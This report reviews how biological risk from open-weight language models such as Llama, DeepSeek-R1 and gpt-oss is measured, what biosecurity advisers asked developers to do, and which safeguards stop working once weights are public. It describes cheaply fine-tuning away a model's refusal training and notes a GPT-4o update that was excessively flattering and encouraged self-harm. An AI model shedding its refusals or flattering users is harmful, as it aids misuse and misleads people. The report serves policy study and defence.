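# How open-weight AI developers responded to biosecurity advice: Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

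## What is an open-weight model, and how is its biological risk measured?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Prominent examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. All of them are large language models, programs that reply to text with text, and they can answer questions about almost any subject that people have written about extensively, including biology. Since about 2023, biosecurity specialists (people who work to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens) have asked whether such a model could help someone succeed in making a biological weapon when they would otherwise have failed. This concern applies to any capable model, but open weights make the risk harder to manage because the developer cannot take the model back after publishing it or see how people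 use it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

The weights of a language model are numbers, usually billions of them, and they hold everything the model has learned. The developer sets them by training: it feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers, little by little, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a file. Someone with the file and sufficiently powerful computers can run the model without asking anybody. (Developers often keep the training data and code to themselves, which is why "open-weight" is a more accurate name than "open-source".)

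Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks, and it costs far less than the original training. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, for instance through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The refusal behavior is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can also weaken its refusals. A test of an open-weight model as released is therefore likely to underestimate what a determined user could get out of it.

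A closed model, by contrast, runs on the developer's servers, and users can only send it requests and receive answers. This lets the developer filter both, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and quickly replace the model. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, so the developer can't see the requests or answers.

People who favour open release give several reasons. Researchers can look inside the model and run experiments they could not run through a company's server. A hospital or law firm can keep confidential records on its own machines. Heavy users may pay less because they only have to cover the hardware. Users also don't have to depend on a single supplier, which could raise its prices, retire a model or cut off a whole country. These considerable benefits come from the user's control over the model, so a developer cannot offer all of them and also keep the power to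 intervene later.

Deleting the download page does not remove the copies that people already have, so much depends on what the developer knows before release. The evidence at that point is often inconclusive. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker finding than showing that a model provides it, and much of the argument over biological risk is about how to get more conclusive results.

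### What "uplift" means

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. A model that correctly explains risky laboratory work provides very little uplift if a search engine turns up an equally good explanation in ten minutes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack that is attributable to the model, relative to public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for an AI system's ability to do complex research faster and with less human expertise. By that definition, a model can provide uplift even if it does nothing a search engine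 doesn't, so the comparative definition is more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

Measuring uplift therefore requires particular people, a particular task and a baseline, which is usually the internet without AI. Marginal risk is a separate comparison of how much danger a new release adds beyond that of the models already public.

### Benchmarks

The most common evidence about a model's biological risk comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can grade. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' tests and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

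The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting of virology experiments, often with images as well as text. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. ProtocolQA uses published laboratory procedures with errors introduced, and the model has to identify which step needs correcting. The version in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 multiple-choice questions. Tacit-knowledge tests are meant to measure the practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up from experience and rarely write down. OpenAI has an unpublished one, and it also used tests of this general kind when it assessed gpt-oss.

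Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between models and over time. A low score is informative, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help to anyone. High scores are harder to interpret, and developers' models now get them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research institute RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Some hard tasks still do, and recent gains are concentrated in those.

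Ho and Berg criticize benchmarks both for this saturation and for a lack of realism. They think ProtocolQA's artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes people actually make, and that an attacker could look up the correct published procedure anyway. They find the virology test considerably more informative, but are still wary of using multiple-choice answers to infer how much a model would help someone in the real world.

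Ho and Berg also object that most of the other tests are too opaque for an outsider to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. Perhaps the scale runs past 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range. Publishing it seems unlikely to help an attacker, though some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is weapons. As far as Ho and Berg knew in June 2025, four of the eight developers had released no information about biological testing. These were xAI and three developers known mainly for open-weight models, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

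They still concluded that the tests make it plausible that models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, though the tests do not provide strong evidence of this. They also concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in turning on stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution.

Having people take a benchmark can make it more realistic. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology benchmarks with or without language models. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which would explain why it is larger than the ratio of the two percentages. The two groups scored about the same on one test, which required long written answers on virology. These results are evidence of a large uplift, but only on tasks done on a computer.

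### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an attack without carrying it out, some using a language model and some using only the internet, and experts score the plans. An early example is RAND's 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which used red teams, groups of people who play the attacker. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, however, the study could have detected only a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

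Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger exercise with 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology. Some planned without the model, some used it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it on one day and revised the plan with it on another. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which plans had involved the model.

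In biology they found no material uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in only 19% of biological cases, compared with 69% of chemical ones, and of the four domains only the radiological one met the criteria for material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and it had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Such strict criteria reduce false alarms but miss some moderate effects, so the result does not rule out some uplift in biology.

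Planning exercises can cover parts of an attack that laboratory studies will not, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. However, they produce only an expert's estimate of whether a plan would work. The expert may approve a plan that would fail in the laboratory, or reject a poor plan that its author might have improved by making mistakes and asking the model about them.

### Laboratory trials

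In a laboratory trial, novices do the work themselves, using harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) calls an improvement in practical ability "real uplift", to distinguish it from an improvement in knowledge. In its pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The groups were far too small to establish whether the model helped, and staff gave hints to people who got stuck. In an earlier version of the setup, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment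 did not have.

The best evidence so far comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work, without human guidance, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

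Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference (P = 0.759). In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of every task, even when they did not finish. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI might therefore have no effect, or even hurt slightly, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for these models and users.

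This result is less reassuring than the headline numbers suggest, because the trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the actual rates, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. But many participants made limited use of the AI (40% never uploaded an image), and a more motivated person might use it more.

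The trial tested only closed models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In that respect, the conditions were close to running an open-weight model at home.

A later reanalysis changes the interpretation more than any of these caveats. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports work by SecureBio and RAND on the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that the problem was a lack of manual skill. The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.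 The 29 may have been abler than average, so this is not a fair estimate of how everyone would have done with good advice. The models had often given wrong advice at a step that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

People who doubt that a chatbot could turn a novice into a weapon-maker usually cite tacit knowledge. They argue that much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and that nobody can acquire it by reading. Ho and Berg point out that multiple-choice tests largely miss this kind of skill, although they suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate its importance.

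In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From his case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they identify what makes a technical project succeed and argue that language models can put those elements into words. They report that the three 2024 models they questioned, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, all gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

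In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay from October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak defend a more graduated version of the claim. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no handbook describes takes years of experience. They hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

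The laboratory trial gives this view some support. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on technique normally learned from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, as one would expect if seeing the work done matters. Brent and McKelvey also showed only that models could give the two of them accurate instructions, while the dispute is over whether a novice could get the same instructions, notice when one was wrong, and carry them out.

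It seems that basic laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, but that nearly all novices still could not complete the whole workflow in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. Bad advice caused some unknown part of that failure, and that part should shrink as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, but neither laboratory trial tested people with such training.

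More trials would help, but time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The 153-person trial took four people more than a year, and developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the benchmark collection that includes ProtocolQA. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This works only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights.

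## What have biosecurity organisations and governments asked developers to do?

Since 2023, biosecurity organisations and governments have asked AI developers to test models for biological risk before release, keep the most dangerous material out of training data and limit access to the riskiest capabilities. Some have also argued that developers should keep the weights of sufficiently dangerous models private. Much of this advice came in submissions to American government agencies, which could turn it into guidance or law. A large share of the advice came from SecureBio, which co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre that has worked on biological threats for more than 25 years.

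### An early warning

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, most of whom worked at MIT or SecureBio, made an early argument for withholding weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). They wanted to know what would happen if a developer published the weights of a future model with excellent refusals. No such model existed, so they used Meta's Llama 2 70B, then the largest open-weight language model, and told participants to be completely open about their pretended intention to cause mass death. Even mediocre refusals should work against someone who admits to that intention, so the model would behave roughly as a much better protected one would.

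Seventeen people, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours asking two versions of a Meta model how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Meta's own version almost always refused. The other, which outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its refusal training, nearly always tried to answer. No participant gathered everything they needed, although one came very close, and the model's mistakes wasted a lot of their time. The fine-tuning cost about $200, while renting the computers to train such a model from scratch would have cost millions.

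Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread the ability to acquire pandemic pathogens, however good the model's safeguards were. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet that capable, but that future models would be.

The exercise is good evidence that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. It is much weaker evidence of uplift because, as the Johns Hopkins center later pointed out, nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated this objection, saying that the model saves people effort and makes a plan look feasible, which affects what people try, and that they never claimed it had secret information. This is plausible, but without a comparison group the exercise can't show how much effort the model saved. RAND's planning study and the 153-person laboratory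 trial had comparison groups, and neither found a significant difference.

One proposal would make developers liable if they released a model's weights or failed to protect them from theft. They would have to pay for any catastrophe the model contributed to, above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, no matter who caused it. Owners of nuclear power plants already have a similar liability. Developers would also have to buy insurance, with premiums that rose with the model's biological capabilities. One advantage is that the government would not have to choose the tests, since insurers would demand good evidence before offering low premiums. However, insurers would have to set premiums for an event that has never happened, using the inconclusive evidence that developers already have.

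### The NTIA inquiry of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a public consultation on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the consultation and received 332 comments.

Organisations disagreed widely about whether to restrict open weights. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to get better at predicting when highly capable AI would arrive, and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed all restrictions, comparing them to past attempts to control encryption, and expected them to slow innovation without reducing the risk. MLCommons, whose safety working group includes both open-weight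 and closed developers, argued that open weights are useful for safety work and that there was room for both open and closed models.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a position between these in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It accepted that public evidence showed no substantial help from existing models in planning biological attacks. But it considered current capabilities a poor guide to the near future, and wanted the government to prepare before the evidence became alarming. It wanted any limits to cover only models that could substantially help someone bring back an extinct or laboratory-only virus with pandemic potential, or create a new pandemic threat.

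One tool the center had in mind was export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and information abroad. They can also restrict publication within the United States, and the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop a company from posting dangerous weights for download. In 2024 the center asked NTIA to work out which capabilities would justify such a step, and whether equivalent models would be available anyway from countries outside American control. It did not ask the department to take that step at the time.

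NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended against restricting open weights at that time, chiefly because the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA considered only marginal risk, and it set a demanding test. The danger from a future open-weight model had to be greater than the danger from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open-weight models already in circulation.

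In biology, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, offered uplift over information on the internet. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since producing a pathogen also takes expertise and equipment. NTIA also thought that restrictions would have considerable drawbacks. They would make it harder for outsiders to study AI models, including for safety, and a ban would have cut off some of the research needed to judge whether it was a good idea. Restrictions might also drive investment and researchers to other countries, and would achieve little if those countries went on publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the publication of weights.

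NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict weights or take other action only if a model crossed one. This plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about four months behind in May 2026. That is very little time for a government to test a capability, decide that it is too dangerous to publish and make the decision binding.

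NTIA recognised much of this problem. It wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after a dangerous model had already been released. Its recommendation seems reasonable for the models of 2024, but it works for later ones only if the government builds the capacity to monitor and respond that it lacked.

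### Testing before release

Testing is the least controversial request. Even NTIA, which declined to recommend restrictions, said the government should set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the Trump administration to have the federal AI Safety Institute, or its successor, develop ways to test models for biosecurity risks, with help from companies.

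The center gave its most detailed advice on testing the same month, when the US standards agency, NIST, was consulting on draft guidance about the misuse of AI. A new appendix to the draft, on biological and chemical risks, suggested that developers document how each safeguard would reduce the danger. In their response, *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) asked how developers were supposed to know which safeguards worked. They suggested adding groups to uplift trials, each using a version of the model with a different level of protection. An open-weight developer could use this design to compare its released model with a copy whose refusals have been removed.

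NIST's draft noted that organisations typically find it more useful to give a model safe substitute tasks than tasks that closely match the creation of a dangerous pathogen. Hanke and colleagues also wanted NIST to recommend against the realistic tasks outright, because they could cause an accident or leave behind instructions for misuse. This is surely right, but it means that even a thorough developer will have to infer the real risk from the substitute tasks.

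Hanke and colleagues also asked for tests of whether a general-purpose language model can help someone misuse a biological AI model, which analyses or designs DNA, proteins and the like. They asked for this because biological models may raise the maximum harm an attacker could do, but are hard for non-experts to use.

SecureBio has given more technical advice in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which sets out principles for biosecurity benchmarks that test AI agents. Agents are models that can use software and carry out tasks in several steps. A good benchmark should give the model the tools it would have in practice, score the results by objective rules, and report how well human experts do on the same tasks, with a careful description of those experts. Liu and colleagues add that tests are more informative when they cover successive steps on a path to harm, since a model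 that excels at one step may fail at the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used ABC-Bench.

Developers of open-weight models also need to test versions that an attacker could create by altering the model. The 2023 executive order pointed in this direction by covering, in effect, any large model that users "could easily modify" to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that, as of early 2024, no study had measured how much a model would help after someone had deliberately trained it on relevant material, such as the virology literature. Developers who run such a test still have to decide how skilled and well funded the hypothetical attacker is, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

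### Training data and access

The advice on data filtering is more recent and more specific. Marshall and colleagues, at SecureBio, sort biological knowledge into three tiers. They would remove the narrowest and most dangerous tier from the training data and have models refuse questions about it. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get help with the second tier, which covers legitimate research that someone could also misuse. Everything else, which is nearly all of biology, would stay open to everyone.

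They built a benchmark from this scheme, with 542 questions written by specialists, and tested 52 models on it. On the questions a public model should refuse, refusal rates ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger version of gpt-oss had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models, at 47.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to the boundary, so it probably refuses a smaller share of ordinary biology questions than this suggests.

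DeepSeek-V3.1 on its own answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard, because one company's strictness achieves little if people can get an answer from a comparably capable model. Their figures measure only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether it was correct or useful. For an open-weight model, the figures cover only the version the developer released.

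Data filtering is attractive for open-weight developers because it happens before the weights exist. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) asked the AI Safety Institute for tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in training datasets. It also asked for policies on sharing weights and on responsible access to models with worrying capabilities. The response concerned biological AI models, so it was not direct advice to the makers of Llama or gpt-oss. The center had also warned NTIA that if a developer leaves a capability out of an open-weight model, someone else can train it back in.

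Restricting access is a compromise between publishing a capability and suppressing it. Vaccine developers, for example, may need tools that would be dangerous if widely available, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that this need does not justify giving the tools to everyone. NTIA discussed giving weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages so that problems could appear while few people had it. Both arrangements are hard to run. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that people can share their credentials and that checking someone's identity does not establish their intentions.

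### Monitoring, incidents and publication

Monitoring is straightforward to recommend for a closed model, but an open-weight developer can do very little of it, so NTIA gave most of it to the government. Officials would watch the leading closed models for early signs of what open models would soon be able to do, and track how quickly open models were catching up. For incident planning, NTIA thought the government might do better to restrict materials than the model itself if a model made it easier to create something physically dangerous. In its December 2024 response, the Johns Hopkins center suggested a forum where companies, officials and biosecurity experts could share information.

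Advisers also want developers to publish more, within limits. NTIA wanted the results of pre-release tests made public "to the extent possible", and Marshall and colleagues want developers to report them in a standard form so that outsiders can compare models. Hanke and colleagues agreed with NIST that some findings should go only to a small group of organisations, and asked that this group protect them with proper cybersecurity. A collection of the most worrying test results would be an obvious target for theft. These requests are compatible, but they leave the developer to decide what is too sensitive to publish. Ho and Berg's complaint about unexplained thresholds shows that a developer can choose to explain very little.

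### Withholding weights above a threshold

Several of these advisers accept that some models would be too dangerous to publish, but they differ over who should decide. Gopal and colleagues would leave the decision largely to developers and their insurers, while the Center for AI Policy wanted high-risk weights kept from wide circulation. The Johns Hopkins center and NTIA each wanted the government to be able to restrict weights, but not to do so yet.

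METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published their own policies on severe risks by December 2025. Nine of the policies defined dangerous levels of capability, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The twelve companies included Meta and OpenAI but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

There is considerable support for the idea of a threshold, but much less agreement on where it should be. OpenAI's "High capability" threshold is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is important because, if the comparison were with today's tools, a model would become less likely to reach the threshold as other companies' models improved. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a model that significantly helps people with a basic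 technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found that developers and policymakers still had no clear, consistently applied boundaries for the capabilities that create the greatest risks.

### What the law requires

Most of these measures are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, but the agreement is not legally binding. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

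The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act does not ban the release of weights as such.

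Companies can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice. According to METR, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each serious danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is close to what advisers had asked for, although each company sets its own tiers.

In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models but also called for tests of national security risks. The NIST draft that Hanke and colleagues commented on is voluntary guidance. States have been more willing to legislate. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law applies in full only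 to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out many smaller open-weight developers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

China's main guidance on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. One of the risks it lists is that AI could help non-experts make biological weapons, and it advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training sets. The framework is not binding. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public, but they mainly cover content and data, and a provider's duties do little to constrain someone abroad who has downloaded the weights.

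In July 2026 Marshall and colleagues still described the field's measures as voluntary, with no shared standards and little outside accountability. This understates the European rules, but it is a fair description of the specific measures that biosecurity advisers want. For example, a developer can comply with the California law without filtering its training data or fine-tuning its model as an attacker would, unless its published framework promises to do so.

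### General advice and advice about one model

Much of the advice went to NTIA, NIST or developers as a group, so no particular company had to answer it. A developer that later filters its training data may be following SecureBio's recommendation or may have had the same idea independently, and there is usually no document explaining why a developer did nothing. The record is much clearer when reviewers give one developer recommendations about one model and the developer publishes what it did with them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

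Four labels are enough to describe the responses:

- **Adopted:** the developer did what the adviser asked, and its own publications show it.
- **Partly adopted:** the developer did some of it, or a weaker version.
- **Declined:** the developer said that it would not do it.
- **No public response:** the developer has published nothing that settles the matter.

"Adopted" means that the developer's conduct matches the advice, whether or not the advice caused it. A company marked "no public response" may have followed a recommendation privately, considered and rejected it, or never read it. This label applies to a developer that publishes no biological test results and gives no reason, even though the public learns no more than it would from a refusal.

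## Which of these measures stop working once the weights are public?

Much of the advice to developers assumes that they run their own models. The developer of a closed model can use deployment safeguards, which are protections on its own servers such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of these. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that monitoring, output screening and the power to revoke access become unenforceable once the weights are public, because they only work while the developer controls the deployment.

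*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the loss of these measures happens one copy at a time. Many people use an open-weight model through a company that runs it for them. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, offers both this option and instructions for running the model yourself. A company that hosts a copy can filter requests and ban customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. A private copy runs on a machine that the user controls, and normally nobody else sees the requests, which gives anyone planning a biological attack a reason to prefer one.

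Private copies of the largest models are expensive to run. In *GLM-5.3*, an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) says the model needs at least 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. The expense keeps out some people, but probably not a well-funded group, and smaller models keep improving.

The measures fall into three groups, depending on how much control they require after release.

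| Measure | What it does for a closed model | What it depends on | What is left after a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cannot be enforced on downloaded copies** | | | |
| Server-side filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Requests passing through the developer's servers | Nothing, unless a host runs its own |
| Monitoring | Reveals patterns of misuse | Sight of users' requests | Nothing on private copies |
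| Account bans | Cut off people who break the rules | Users needing an account | A private copy needs no account |
| Identity checks | Limit risky capabilities to vetted people | Control over who gets access | Anyone can pass on a copy |
| Later fixes | Correct the model for everyone at once | A single central copy | Users choose whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model away from everyone | A single central copy | Existing copies keep working |
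| Protection from theft | Keeps the other controls in place | Secret weights | No purpose |
| **Can be offered but not enforced** | | | |
| Companion filter models | Screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Works if the user keeps it on |
| Licences and use policies | Set rules, which bans can back up | Detection and legal action | Influence mainly law-abiding users |
| Filters on the developer's hosted service | Cover every user | People using that service | Cover only that service |
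| Removal from hosting sites | Not needed | The sites' cooperation | Slows new downloads |
| **Still apply** | | | |
| Data filtering | Limits what the model learns | Choices made before training | Remains, though others can train the model further |
| Testing before release | Informs the release decision | Time and expertise | Must also cover altered versions |
| Staged release | Exposes problems while few people have access | Willingness to stop | Works until the last stage |
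| Not releasing | Keeps the model from the public | The developer's decision, and security | Available only before publication |
| DNA synthesis screening | Stops some dangerous orders | Companies that make DNA | Unchanged |

### Controls that need the developer's servers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers permanently give up monitoring, filters and user bans when they publish a model's weights, because these measures require control over access. Refusal training stays with the model, but in AISI's view it is often easy to reverse. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. Those results do not show how the models would respond to biological requests.

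Open-weight developers do not necessarily dispute that some safeguards stop working once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It adapts a general framework that manages intermediate risks with identity checks, restrictions on requests and answers, and oversight of where people use the model. All three measures depend on the developer controlling the connection between the user and the model, so the open-weight version had to rely on other measures.

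Tse and colleagues also conclude that open-weight models should face lower capability thresholds. A closed model with a worrying ability may be acceptable because its deployment safeguards reduce the risk, but an open-weight model with the same ability has fewer protections. This argument is more credible coming from a company that publishes weights, since a lower threshold would restrict its own releases.

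Protecting the weights from theft also becomes pointless once they are public. Every deployment safeguard on a closed model depends on that protection, so keeping a model closed gives the developer more control only while its security holds. A thief would have a private copy, possibly of a model the developer had judged too dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

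### A weakness found a month after release

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A month later, outside researchers discover that the model gives much more useful advice on a dangerous laboratory task than the tests suggested.

If the model is closed, the developer can tighten its filters the same day, though this means refusing some legitimate questions. It can search any records it has kept for people who asked about the task, and ban those who seem to be planning harm. It can then retrain the model or go back to an older one, and everyone gets the change at once. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to a previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Going back to an older version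 stops the model from giving more bad answers, but doesn't undo those already given.

Whether a hosted copy of an open-weight model gets fixed depends on who hosts it. The developer can correct the copy on its own service as easily as it could correct a closed model. Other hosts have to hear about the problem and decide whether to install the new version or add a filter. A large cloud company would probably do one or the other. A small company that had fine-tuned the old version for its customers would have to repeat that work to switch, and might not bother.

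Nothing happens to a private copy unless its owner wants it to. The developer does not know who has one and cannot check what anyone has asked it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that, once the models are out, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access if determined attackers alter them. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. (Many of those were probably repeat or automated downloads, but even a small fraction would be far too many copies to recall.)

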